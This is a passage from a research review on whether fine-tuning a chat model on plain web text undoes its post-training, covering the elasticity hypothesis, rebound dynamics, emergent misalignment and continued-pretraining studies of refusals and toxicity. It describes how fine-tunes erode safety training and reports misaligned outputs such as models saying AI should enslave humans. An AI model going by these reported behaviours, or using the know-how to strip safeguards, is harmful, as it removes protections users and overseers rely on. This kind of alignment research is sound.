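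## Whether further training pulls a model back toward its pretraining

If a fine-tune on web text recovers part of a base model, the cause may be further training itself rather than the web text. According to the elasticity hypothesis, further training tends to move an aligned model back toward its pretraining distribution, even when the new data is unrelated to pretraining. FineWeb would then be only a convenient dataset for further training, and Morris's model could have ended up closer to OpenAI's base model than it would have by imitating FineWeb alone.

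### Inverse alignment and elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, introduced the hypothesis together with a definition of what it means to undo alignment. Take an initial model θ₀ and align it on a dataset to get θ₁. Then train θ₁ on a second dataset, much smaller than the first, to get θ₀′. The second step is inverse alignment if

ρ(θ₀′, θ₀) ≤ ε

where ρ measures how differently two models behave and ε is a tolerance. A model is elastic if some simple procedure and some small dataset achieve this.

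Morris claims to have recovered the base distribution with some error. This would be inverse alignment, with his error as ε. Checking the claim would require the base model, which is missing, and the size of OpenAI's post-training data, to confirm that Morris used much less data.

The definition requires only that a little further training can return the model to its pretrained behavior. The claim that further training pulls a model back toward its pretraining is stronger, because it covers training that isn't aimed at restoring the base model's behavior. Ji and colleagues also make this stronger claim and support it with a theorem and experiments.

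### The compression argument

A program can use a language model to compress text, storing each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The total number of bits is the training loss in different units, so training a model to predict a dataset also trains it to compress that dataset. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so compressing one dataset better can mean compressing another worse.

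The theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is small and stands for alignment, and D₃ is a still smaller addition that stands for a later fine-tune. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. As D₃ grows, the model's compression of the two older datasets changes, and Ji and colleagues derive that

change on D₂ ≈ constant × k × change on D₁

With ten trillion tokens of pretraining text and one billion tokens of alignment data, k is 10,000. If the fine-tune changed the loss on pretraining text by 0.00001 per token, it would change the loss on alignment data by about 0.1, ignoring the constant. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiff spring stretches much less than the soft one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so fine-tuning would mostly damage alignment and leave pretraining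 nearly intact.

### Where the theorem and fine-tuning part ways

The theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, as well as its size allows. Developers train on them one after another, and that makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain request is followed by a refusal 1% of the time in pretraining text and 90% of the time in alignment data. For k = 10,000, the best single prediction for the combined data is

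(10,000 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.90) / 10,001 = 0.01009

A joint compressor would refuse about 1% of the time, which would mean that alignment had never worked. The theorem leaves out two reasons why real chat models refuse far more often: alignment comes last in training, and the chat template indicates which kind of text the model is reading.

During a fine-tune, the loss depends only on the current weights and the new data, so the pretraining documents can affect training only through the weights. Pretraining could have left structure there that is harder to disturb than what post-training added, which would produce something like elasticity. A count of tokens can't establish this, because it depends on how networks learn.

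The theorem also gives a ratio between the two changes, but both are tiny. The formulas in the paper's proof put the change on alignment data on the order of 1/k times the size of D₃ relative to D₂. If D₃ is a tenth the size of D₂ and k is 10,000, that comes to roughly 0.00001, and the change on pretraining data is about 10,000 times smaller, so neither would show up in a model's behaviour.

Even the direction of the effect in the theorem is uncertain, because Ji and colleagues are inconsistent about what their normalized compression rate means. They define it as a constant minus the code length, so a higher rate should mean better compression, but in their text they treat a higher rate as worse. By their definition, the theorem implies that the new data slightly improves the compression of both older datasets.

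Morris's experiment also violates the theorem's assumption that the three datasets are independent. FineWeb pages are much like the text in any large pretraining corpus, so imitation alone could explain his result. That makes the result poor evidence for elasticity. A better test would train the model on data that resembles neither its pretraining data nor its alignment data, and check whether it still moves toward its base.

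### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of elasticity. One, which they call resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretraining should be harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on each of three datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), truthful answers (TruthfulQA) and safe answers (BeaverTails). They saved each model at three points during fine-tuning and collected each saved version's answers to new prompts. Then they trained the earlier versions on the later versions' answers, and vice versa.

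Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss between the first and last versions was 0.1666 backward and 0.2346 forward. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 on TruthfulQA. The consistency is impressive, but the two directions also used different starting models and different text, and loss depends partly on how predictable the text is. The later version was also trained from the earlier one, which may make the earlier version's answers easier to relearn. None of the comparisons trained a model toward the base model's own output.

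The other consequence is rebound, meaning that a more thoroughly aligned model should fall back faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails. Models with more positive training scored better at first, dropped faster after a little negative training and ended up scoring worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the model being close to its pretraining distribution.

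The crossing of the curves is surprising because starting higher can explain why a model's score falls further, but not why it ends below the score of a model that started lower. The slowing is less informative, because training toward any fixed target, here negative reviews or unsafe answers, is fast at first and slows as the model approaches it. Data chosen to oppose the trained behaviour would reverse it whether or not there was a pull from pretraining.

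Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found a stronger rebound in the larger ones. The rebound was also stronger in TinyLlama checkpoints that had been pretrained on more text. The hypothesis predicts both trends, though larger models also tend to learn faster from a few examples of any kind of data. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern with film reviews when they trained on negative ones first and positive ones afterward. All of these tests used opposed data, so they don't show the effect of unrelated data or ordinary web pages.

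Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, because they measured the distance to the pretrained model after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. They compared 3,000 examples that called for large weight changes with 3,000 that called for moderate ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B both ended up nearer to their pretrained versions, and further from their aligned ones, after the first set than after the second. For Llama, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 after the first set and 0.68 after the second, while the divergence from the aligned model was 0.14 and 0.06. For Qwen, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 and 0.18, and the divergence from the aligned model was 0.25 and 0.17.

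That is evidence that the models moved toward their pretrained versions, but the training data could have caused this without any pull from pretraining. The examples that called for large changes mostly had terse answers, which a chat model rarely gives and a base model may well give. Bach and colleagues also compared the training gradients with the direction in weight space from the aligned model back to the pretrained one, using only the weights that alignment had changed most. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the overlap was at most 0.28 in parts of the last layer and about zero in the middle layers.

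### Rebound force and driving force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same fragility without reference to dataset sizes. They split the effect of one fine-tuning step on the probability of an aligned answer into two parts. The driving force depends on the new data and raises that probability if the data look more like the model's aligned answers than like its other answers. The rebound force depends on the model's current answers and works against whichever kind is dominant, more strongly if those answers are all alike.

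In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and training on one token has no side effects on others. Let s be the probability of an aligned answer, aᵢ the probability of token i among aligned answers, nᵢ its probability among the rest, pᵢ its frequency in the new data and η the learning rate. Then

Δs = η s(1 − s) [ Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − nᵢ) − s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ nᵢ² ]

The first sum in the brackets is the driving force, and the other two terms are the rebound force. The sums of squares measure how narrow each distribution is. Such a sum is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over ten.

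Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same token, and spreads its other answers evenly over ten tokens. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the model also spread its refusals evenly over ten tokens, the force would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. With no driving force, the probability of refusal would therefore fall about 11 times as fast when the model always refuses with the same token.

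This formula does not include the base model. With the stock refusal, the rebound force is zero when s is about 9%, whatever share of requests the base model refused. The rebound force is the part of ordinary training that lowers the probability of the model's current answers so that the probability of the answers in the data can rise. It does not act separately from the data, since the two forces cancel exactly if the new data match the model's current answers.

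The full version multiplies both forces by a factor for how strongly training on one piece of text affects predictions on another. If web pages and chat prompts affect each other only slightly, a fine-tune on web pages should have little effect on refusals under the chat template and more effect on behaviour on bare text.

Huang and colleagues tested the account on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, after a short round of instruction training. They trained the models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, with 8,192 examples per stage. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the first stage lasted. When they reversed the order, training models on harmful advice and then on good advice, the harmful behaviour vanished within a few steps. Bad behaviour acquired in a fine-tune was as easy to reverse as good behaviour. Both reversals led back toward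 the starting point, so they are also consistent with elasticity.

Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, varied answers from another model, or those answers rewritten in ten styles. The narrower the refusals, the faster later training removed them, as the formula predicts. This was true even when the later training used Alpaca's ordinary instructions instead of unsafe answers.

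The Alpaca result is the closest either paper comes to a test with neutral data. But the models had already trained on Alpaca in the preliminary round, just before they learned to refuse, so the result can't separate a general pull from the effect of repeating familiar data. It may still be a fair guide to Morris's case, because a fine-tune on web text also returns a model to familiar data.

### Traces of earlier training

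If fine-tuning returned a model to its earlier state, no trace of the training in between should remain. To test this, Huang and colleagues reversed each model's training and picked the checkpoint whose behaviour score matched the model's original one, to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment. They then measured the probability that checkpoint assigned to the data from the first stage.

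The table gives the average log probability per token for Gemma-2-2B in one of three runs, by number of steps in the first stage. The column for zero steps shows the base model.

| First-stage data | 0 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |

The models no longer wrote more positive reviews than before, but they still gave each token of the old positive reviews a probability 11% to 13% higher on average. Over a 100-token review, even the smaller difference would make the review about 44,000 times as probable. The same happened in the other two runs.

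Part of this gap may not come from the first stage. The base model had not been through the reversal either, and training on negative film reviews teaches a model about film reviews in general. The trend from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence, since all of those models went through both stages. It is small for reviews, at 0.019 per token, and larger for safe answers, at 0.111. But models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer reversal, so the reversal might explain some of the trend too.

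Retraining gave a more practical sign of the same thing. Huang and colleagues trained the matched checkpoints on the first-stage data again. Models that had originally trained on that data for longer relearned it faster, and this held for safety, sentiment in both directions and harmful advice. All the checkpoints started from nearly the same score, so the difference must come from something the score didn't measure.

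Such a model counts as inversely aligned if ρ is the rate of safe answers and ε is half a point, but not if ρ is the probability of the old training data and ε is small. Huang and colleagues consider their result compatible with elasticity, but they point out that a pull toward pretraining can't by itself explain why the remnants depend on a model's history. Their own theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data, and OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning for gpt-oss.

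### Is emergent misalignment a return to the base model?

The boldest claim of reversion comes from a different line of research. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

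Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code wore away the model's alignment and brought back the base model's behaviour, rather than creating anything new. The paper compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and the version misaligned by insecure code. The most striking comparison uses a single exchange, in which the assistant says it wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base and misaligned models assigned this answer similar probabilities, and the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower one. A second comparison, of likely next words after "I wish I could", comes from the same exchange.

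Giordani also reports averages over 400 examples from each of nine datasets, and these are more informative. They include the log probability of the answers and the entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. From those averages one can work out what share of the gap between the instruction-tuned model and the base model the misaligned version closed:

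| Dataset | Share closed, log probability | Share closed, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 1.57 | 0.29 |
| Alpaca | 1.47 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| Toxic | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Toxic QA | 0.90 | 0.44 |

A model that had returned to its base would have covered close to 100% of the distance to the base model in both log probability and entropy. The misaligned model went past the base model in log probability on eight of the nine datasets, but covered between 25% and 44% of the distance in entropy.

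The pattern is also the same for good and bad answers. The instruction-tuned model assigned lower probability than the base model did to truthful answers and harmless instructions, as well as to toxic ones, and the insecure-code training raised all of these probabilities. Giordani acknowledges this similarity. Most likely, a chat model assigns high probability to its own wording, and further training on almost any text by someone else weakens that tendency. That would be a loss of style, which doesn't explain why a model would recommend violence.

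Giordani's other evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Giordani uses the average difference in activity between the instruction-tuned and base models to define a direction. The misaligned model stays close to the instruction-tuned one along this direction in early layers, then drifts toward the base model from about layer 30. But this doesn't measure how far the model has moved in other directions. Giordani also reports that insecure code and the same code requested for teaching produce opposing training signals. But the method first subtracts the overall average, which makes the averages of two equal-sized groups exact opposites whenever they differ at all.

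Controls with harmless code are harder to reconcile with the claim. Betley and colleagues trained models in nearly the same way on secure code, and also on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class. Neither produced similar misalignment. If further training by itself returned models to their base behaviour, training on secure code should have done so too. If only insecure code has this effect because it opposes alignment, then the content of the data explains the misalignment better than elasticity does.

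Betley and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code, so the insecure code must have added behavior that the base model didn't already have. They had to place the questions inside a web program to get answers other than code, which makes the comparison with ordinary chat less direct. In their other experiments, models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, which would be surprising if the models had simply lost their alignment.

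Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned this version about as much as the ordinary one, so the loss of safety training can't be the main cause. But the version without refusal training had still been trained as an assistant, so the experiment doesn't rule out the loss of other post-training as a cause.

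Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which fits the view of the assistant as one character among many. They found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a toxic persona. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the fine-tune selects a malicious character that the model learned from pretraining text. This does not restore the base model, which can write as that character but has no particular tendency to do so.

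*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as an acquired character that leaves general abilities intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models also lost some of their ability to play assigned roles consistently. In the misaligned Qwen3-235B, the differences between roles occupied fewer dimensions than in the original model or one trained on harmless data.

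Reversion may still explain a small part of what happens. When Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during training, the probabilities of misaligned choices changed rapidly at first with both secure and insecure code. The two groups separated only after about 40 steps, when the probabilities kept rising with insecure code and levelled off or fell with secure code. The shared early change could be a general weakening of the effects of post-training, which fine-tuning on web pages might also cause.

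### What each account predicts for web text

Elasticity predicts that the choice of data matters little. A chat model should move toward its base model in refusals and style whether it trains on FineWeb or on an equal amount of computer code or chess games. The movement should slow as the model nears its base model, and it should be faster in larger models. The base model itself should hardly change when it trains on FineWeb.

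If Huang and colleagues are right, the content and format of the data matter a lot. Training on web pages should then change behaviour most on text that resembles web pages and least under the chat template, and stock refusals should disappear before varied ones. Morris's model fits this account better than a uniform pull toward pretraining, because it still behaved like an assistant inside the template. Tests of other models with and without a template mostly support the same conclusion.

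The persona account predicts that training on FineWeb won't make a model malicious, because its pages contain plenty of unpleasant characters but no assistant who consistently harms the people it is helping. The tuned model might continue a harmful document or comply with a harmful request without volunteering harmful advice in reply to an innocent question. If it volunteered such advice about as often as the base model does, Giordani's explanation would be more plausible.

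To test whether a chat model has truly returned to its base model's state, researchers could train it on web pages until it refuses as rarely as the base model, then train both on the same few hundred examples of good assistant behaviour. If the return were real, the chat model would need as many examples as the base model to relearn that behaviour. Work by Wang and colleagues suggests that it would need fewer. They completely removed emergent misalignment from a model with about 200 harmless examples, which is very few if the model had to learn its alignment from scratch.

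## How much changes when a chat model is trained on ordinary text

Elasticity and Huang and colleagues' theory predict different effects of training a chat model on plain text. Several groups have tried such training, usually to teach a chat model a language or a subject from plain documents, because most languages have far more web pages than training conversations. Developers call this continued pretraining. *RE-Adapt* (2024) notes that people generally avoid applying it directly to a chat model, because the model tends to forget what it learned earlier. Morris wanted this forgetting, and two of the studies measured it by comparing the trained model with the true base model.

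### A billion tokens of Chinese

Li and Lee (2024) ran the closest controlled experiment in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on one billion tokens of general Traditional Chinese text from websites and news pages, and compared the result with the original chat model and its base model.

They trained eleven versions. One updated every weight, six updated only part of the network, and four used small adapters. Their LoRA adapter had rank 8, covered only the query and value matrices of attention, and had 4.2 million parameters, or 0.062% of the model. They trained it once at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for full training, and once at ten times that rate.

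Li and Lee ran the tests in English and in machine-translated Chinese. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is based on how much probability the model gives to the true answers. For ToxiGen, the model responds to statements about minority groups, and a classifier counts the toxic replies. For BOLD, the model continues openings from Wikipedia, and the score is based on how positive the text is. Li and Lee also measured how many four-token sequences were repeats and which language the model replied in.

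The table gives each score, with the share of the gap closed in brackets. Li and Lee report only the scores, and the shares were calculated from those scores for this report.

| Test | Chat | Base | All weights | LoRA, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | LoRA, 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | 44.6 | 39.0 | 40.2 (79%) | 43.6 (18%) | 42.5 (38%) |
| TruthfulQA, Chinese | 49.7 | 45.9 | 48.5 (32%) | 49.1 (16%) | 48.9 (21%) |
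| Toxic replies (%), English | 0.03 | 20.30 | 0.05 (0.1%) | 0.03 (0%) | 0.07 (0.2%) |
| Toxic replies (%), Chinese | 0.22 | 24.80 | 5.74 (22%) | 0.79 (2%) | 7.97 (32%) |
| Positive tone, English | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.52 (56%) | 0.64 (8%) | 0.57 (36%) |
| Positive tone, Chinese | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.34 (76%) | 0.63 (13%) | 0.35 (74%) |
| Repetition, English | 0.080 | 0.843 | 0.137 (7%) | 0.094 (2%) | 0.169 (12%) |
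| Repetition, Chinese | 0.103 | 0.796 | 0.552 (65%) | 0.244 (20%) | 0.621 (75%) |
| Chinese replies to Chinese prompts (%) | 0.95 | 79.45 | 83.50 (105%) | 28.85 (36%) | 90.85 (115%) |

The shares range from 0.1% to 105% with full training, which is hard to reconcile with a general pull toward the base model. The model's style changed a lot in Chinese, becoming repetitive and less upbeat. Its rate of toxic output in English barely changed, although the base model's rate was hundreds of times higher. When asked in English to compare Java and Python, the fully trained model still wrote an assistant's numbered list, but it now wrongly claimed that Python doesn't manage memory automatically. When asked in Chinese about Mexico City, it replied in Chinese and soon began repeating that the city has a long history and rich cultural resources.

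Knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, the chat model scored 46.6%, the base model 46.5% and the fully trained model 49.1%. Because the chat and base models differ by only 0.1 percentage points, the share of the gap closed is meaningless here.

### How much of this is the language

The chat model replied to Chinese prompts in English 99% of the time, so its low toxicity score on Chinese prompts mostly measured its English replies. After training it usually replied in Chinese, and Meta had probably done much less safety training in that language. Li and Lee noticed that the versions that wrote more Chinese were also more toxic. Dividing the rate of toxic replies by the rate of Chinese replies gives between 5% and 9% for all eight versions that mostly replied in Chinese, and 31% for the base model. This estimate is rough because Li and Lee measured the reply language on sentences from TED talks,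 not on ToxiGen. But it suggests that much of the 22% came from the switch to Chinese, and that the trained models were still far less toxic in Chinese than the base model.

Repetition is better evidence of reversion. In Li and Lee's Chinese corpus, 14% of four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 55% in the fully trained model's text. For 20-token sequences, the figures were 2.5% and 42%. The model can't have learned to repeat itself this much by imitating the corpus. Base models often get stuck in loops when the most probable token is nearly always chosen, as it was in Li and Lee's experiment. Post-training had mostly stopped Llama 2 from doing this, and the training on Chinese text seems to have undone that. But a weak command of Chinese could also produce loops, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

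### What the chat template may have protected

When a test required the model to write text, Li and Lee put the prompts for the chat model and its descendants in Llama 2's chat template. The base model had no template, so its 20% toxicity in English was measured on continuations of bare prompts. The gap between the two models therefore reflects differences in both weights and prompt format. The 0.1% share shows that the assistant stayed inoffensive in English under the template, but not what the trained model would have written after a bare English prompt, the kind of prompt Morris used to test his model.

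For TruthfulQA, Li and Lee instead placed six worked examples before each question and compared the probabilities of ready-made answers. They mention no template for this test. English scores moved much further on it than English toxicity did, as one would expect if training mainly changed the default format and left the assistant behavior intact. But English tone moved 56% of the way to the base model under the template, so the assistant behavior must also have changed somewhat.

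The 79% for TruthfulQA is also less precise than it looks. The whole gap is 5.6 points, so each point is 18% of it, and with 817 questions each score has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. Training on Chinese text also moved the English score further than the Chinese score, which is odd because the effects were otherwise concentrated in the language of the training text.

### Learning rate and the choice of weights

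At the lower learning rate, LoRA changed the model much less than full training did on nearly every measure. At the higher rate, it changed Chinese toxicity, repetition and reply language more than full training did, while still training only 0.062% of the parameters. Raising the rate tenfold increased the share for Chinese toxicity from 2% to 32%. For these behaviours, the learning rate mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full training. Li and Lee didn't try full training at the higher rate, which might have changed the model even more.

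A small enough adapter did limit the change. (IA)³ has 614,400 parameters and only rescales some of the network's internal signals. After training with it, the model still replied to Chinese prompts in English 96% of the time, even at the higher learning rate.

Freezing parts of the network helped less. Training only the attention matrices closed 68% of the gap on English TruthfulQA, and training only the feed-forward matrices closed 59%. It is uncertain which matrices Morris adapted, but these results suggest that training either kind can change a chat model substantially.

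Morris's run was gentler than Li and Lee's in most other respects. They used five to 40 times as much text. Each of their steps covered four million tokens, so one pass over the data took about 250 steps. The limit on how far Adam could move a trained parameter would then be 0.0075 in their weaker LoRA run and 0.075 in their stronger one, compared with about 0.003 in Morris's. On this crude measure, his adapter could change the model less than the one that closed 18% of the TruthfulQA gap. But his adapter had 14 times as many parameters, and he trained it on English, which his model already knew well.

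Li and Lee's results may not predict his. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. A new language also gives a model much more to learn than familiar English does. Finally, Li and Lee never tested whether the model refused harmful requests, and a model can avoid slurs and still explain how to pick a lock.

### News articles and Llama 3

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, used a newer model and ordinary news. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on articles published between December 2023 and September 2024, in amounts of 100 million, 500 million and one billion tokens. They don't name the articles' languages and mention no adapter, so they probably updated all the weights. They also tested the base model, which allows the same calculation of shares:

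| Test | Chat | Base | 100 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 35.3 | 9.1 | 29.2 (23%) | 26.8 (32%) | 22.6 (49%) |
| GSM8K, right answer | 75.1 | 49.6 | 69.2 (23%) | 68.1 (27%) | 68.0 (28%) |
| GSM8K, right answer in the set layout | 75.0 | 49.2 | 65.4 (37%) | 59.7 (59%) | 55.4 (76%) |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 (−2%) | 51.6 (2%) | 51.7 (0%) |

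IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, and the row counts only prompts where the model obeyed all of them. One of the two mathematics rows measures whether the model solves school problems, and the other also requires the answer to follow a prescribed layout. After a billion tokens, the model had moved about a quarter of the way to its base on the first measure and three quarters of the way on the second. It lost its formatting habits much sooner than its ability to solve the problems.

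The TruthfulQA score didn't change at all, which suggests that Li and Lee's 79% was specific to their setup. The two experiments used different models and different scoring, since Jindal and colleagues put no worked examples before the questions, and possibly different languages. We therefore can't assume that training on plain text makes a chat model less truthful.

The smallest run used 100 million tokens, making it the closest in size to Morris's, which used 24 to 197 million. It closed 23% of the gap in following instructions, and ten times as much text only about doubled that. The comparison is loose because Jindal and colleagues assume five passes over the data when they estimate the computing required, and if they trained that way, the model saw 500 million tokens in the smallest run. They also don't mention a chat template, and the chat model's starting score on IFEval is low for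 Llama 3, so they may have tested without a template, where one would expect the largest changes.

### Wear or reversal

Jindal and colleagues also trained the base model on the same news, a control that a test of recovery needs. Its IFEval score rose only from 9.1% to 9.8% after a billion tokens. The chat model's decline therefore brought its score closer to the base model's, whether or not the base model had been trained on the news. The TruthfulQA result is less simple because training on the news raised the base model's score from 43.9% to 47.4%, toward the chat model's.

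They then added the original difference between the chat and base weights to the news-trained base model. The resulting model followed all the instructions in 37.5% of prompts, slightly more than the original chat model and far more than the chat model trained directly on news, which did so in 22.6%. *Chat Vector* (2023) similarly reports that adding the weight difference to a Llama 2 base model after continued pretraining and fine-tuning worked better than giving the chat model the same training.

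Both routes taught the model the same articles, so if learning the news had damaged instruction following by overwriting it, the combined model should have got worse too. The chat model must therefore have changed in some further way, most likely by lowering its loss on news partly through becoming less of an assistant. That would mean the training partly reversed post-training, as Morris supposed, and did not just overwrite it with new material.

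The mathematics scores fit this explanation less well. When answers had to follow a set format, the combined model scored 49.5%, below the 55.4% of the chat model trained directly on news. Training on news also made the base model worse at following the format, cutting its score from 49.2% to 39.0%, although it solved nearly as many problems as before. So some of the chat model's apparent reversion is a side effect of training on news that isn't specific to chat models.

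### A small adapter on 20 million tokens

Neither study that tested a base model trained a modern chat model with a small adapter. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) did so in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, but they did not test the base model. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct on raw web text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using 200 million tokens per language and no chat template. They tried both full training and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, with a target rank of 8.

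They tested the models in English. Their safety score is an average over the suite that OLMo's developers use, which mainly checks that a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so it measures refusals much more directly than ToxiGen does. Full training lowered the score from 85.1% to 79.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 82.1% to 73.7% for the 13-billion-parameter model. With the adapter, the scores fell less, to 82.4% and 79.9%.

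They repeated the experiment for Igbo with only 20 million tokens, about as many as the lower estimate for Morris's run. The results for the 7-billion model, in per cent, were:

| Test in English | Original | Full, 20 million | Adapter, 20 million | Full, 200 million | Adapter, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.5 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 36.9 | 66.9 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 32.6 | 17.1 | 30.6 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
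| Safety | 85.1 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 |

AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge the answers against GPT-4's. After training on 20 million tokens, the adapter left all three scores close to the original model's. After 200 million, it preserved instruction following but lost slightly more safety than full training did. In Nepali, the adapter preserved more safety, scoring 84.2% compared with 77.0% for full training, so adapters don't reliably preserve safety better than full training.

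These drops in safety are small compared with those that some other kinds of training can cause. For example, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that 66% of harmful prompts succeeded on Llama 2 7B after it was trained on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

Some of the damage in these models clearly comes from the new training text rather than from a return to the base model. Asked in English how to care for a wooden table, a version with half of its weights trained on Igbo replied in a mixture of English and Igbo, which a mostly English base model would be very unlikely to do. Mixing languages would lower the helpfulness scores even if none of the base model's behavior had returned. Training on English web pages would leave no such obvious mark, so in Morris's case it is harder to tell whether the model is imitating the new text or returning to its base behavior.

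Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which weights to train. Training the weights most useful for predicting the new text cut the 7-billion-parameter model's chat and instruction scores by 27.7% on average. Freezing a random half of each matrix's columns and training the rest cut them by 18.2%. Apparently the assistant also depends on the weights most useful for predicting the new text, though the first method also changed which weights it trained as training went on, which let the damage spread to more of them.

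The choice of matrices mattered even more in another of their comparisons. When they trained a small selection of feed-forward weights on Igbo, about as many weights as in a rank-8 LoRA, the model kept 92% of its GSM8K score. When they also trained a small selection of attention's output weights, the score fell by 62%, and MMLU fell from 61.8% to 39.3%. Reverting to base-model behavior wouldn't cause that much loss of general knowledge, so the second result shows damage to the model instead. It also shows how much the open question about Morris's attention matrices could matter.

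### Putting the template back

Training the weights outside the transformer layers can also damage a chat model. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chat models on plain text in seven languages. They updated the token embeddings, the output layer, and the first two and last two transformer layers. Plain text never contains the chat template's tokens, so training steadily lowers the probability the output layer gives them, including the token that ends a turn.

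To repair the models, they averaged the models' layers with those of the original chat model and copied back its weights for the template tokens. With Llama 3.1, averaging alone gave 39% on IFEval and 37% on GSM8K. Also copying the token weights raised these to 47% and 58%. Copying without averaging gave 34% on IFEval, so most of the damage was outside the template tokens' weights. Morris's adapter didn't change the embeddings or the output layer, which may be one reason his model still worked under its template.

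Their safety results conflict with Li and Lee's. On two tests of hate speech in the new languages, the chat models scored better after training on plain text than before. These tests compared the probabilities of harmless and hateful sentences, whereas Li and Lee counted toxic replies. The original models were also weak in these languages, so better language skills alone might have raised their scores.

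Other researchers have put the training text itself into the chat template. *InstructionCP* (Chen and Lee, 2024) reports that this preserved conversational ability and the effects of training on human preferences while the model learned a new language. *IKnow* (2025) similarly turns plain text into instructions and responses, in models of up to three billion parameters. Chen and Lee's result does not necessarily contradict the idea that leaving out the template protects the assistant, because they used 100 million tokens of high-quality instruction-following data, so their model was still being trained to act as an assistant. Training on raw FineWeb pages inside a template might well weaken the assistant's behaviour instead.

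### The missing experiment

The method closest in form to Morris's comes from research on model behaviour, where researchers give a model a new belief by training it on invented documents written as if the belief were true. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with a rank-32 LoRA adapter on attention, the feed-forward layers and the output layer, using about 1,000 documents, two million tokens and no chat data. Its learning rate is 250 times Morris's, so each trained parameter can move about eight times as far, even though training lasts only 50 steps. The method is useful for studying an assistant's behaviour only if the model still acts like an assistant after training. But each set of documents teaches one or two chosen facts, so it doesn't test the effect of generic text.

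None of these studies trains a small adapter on general English web text, and no published study seems to have done so and compared the result with the true base model. Yamaguchi and colleagues come close with an adapter trained on 20 million tokens of Igbo pages. To fill the gap, their experiment would need to train on FineWeb instead, include OLMo 2's base model in the comparison, and run each test with and without the chat template.

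## Whether refusals survive small harmless fine-tunes

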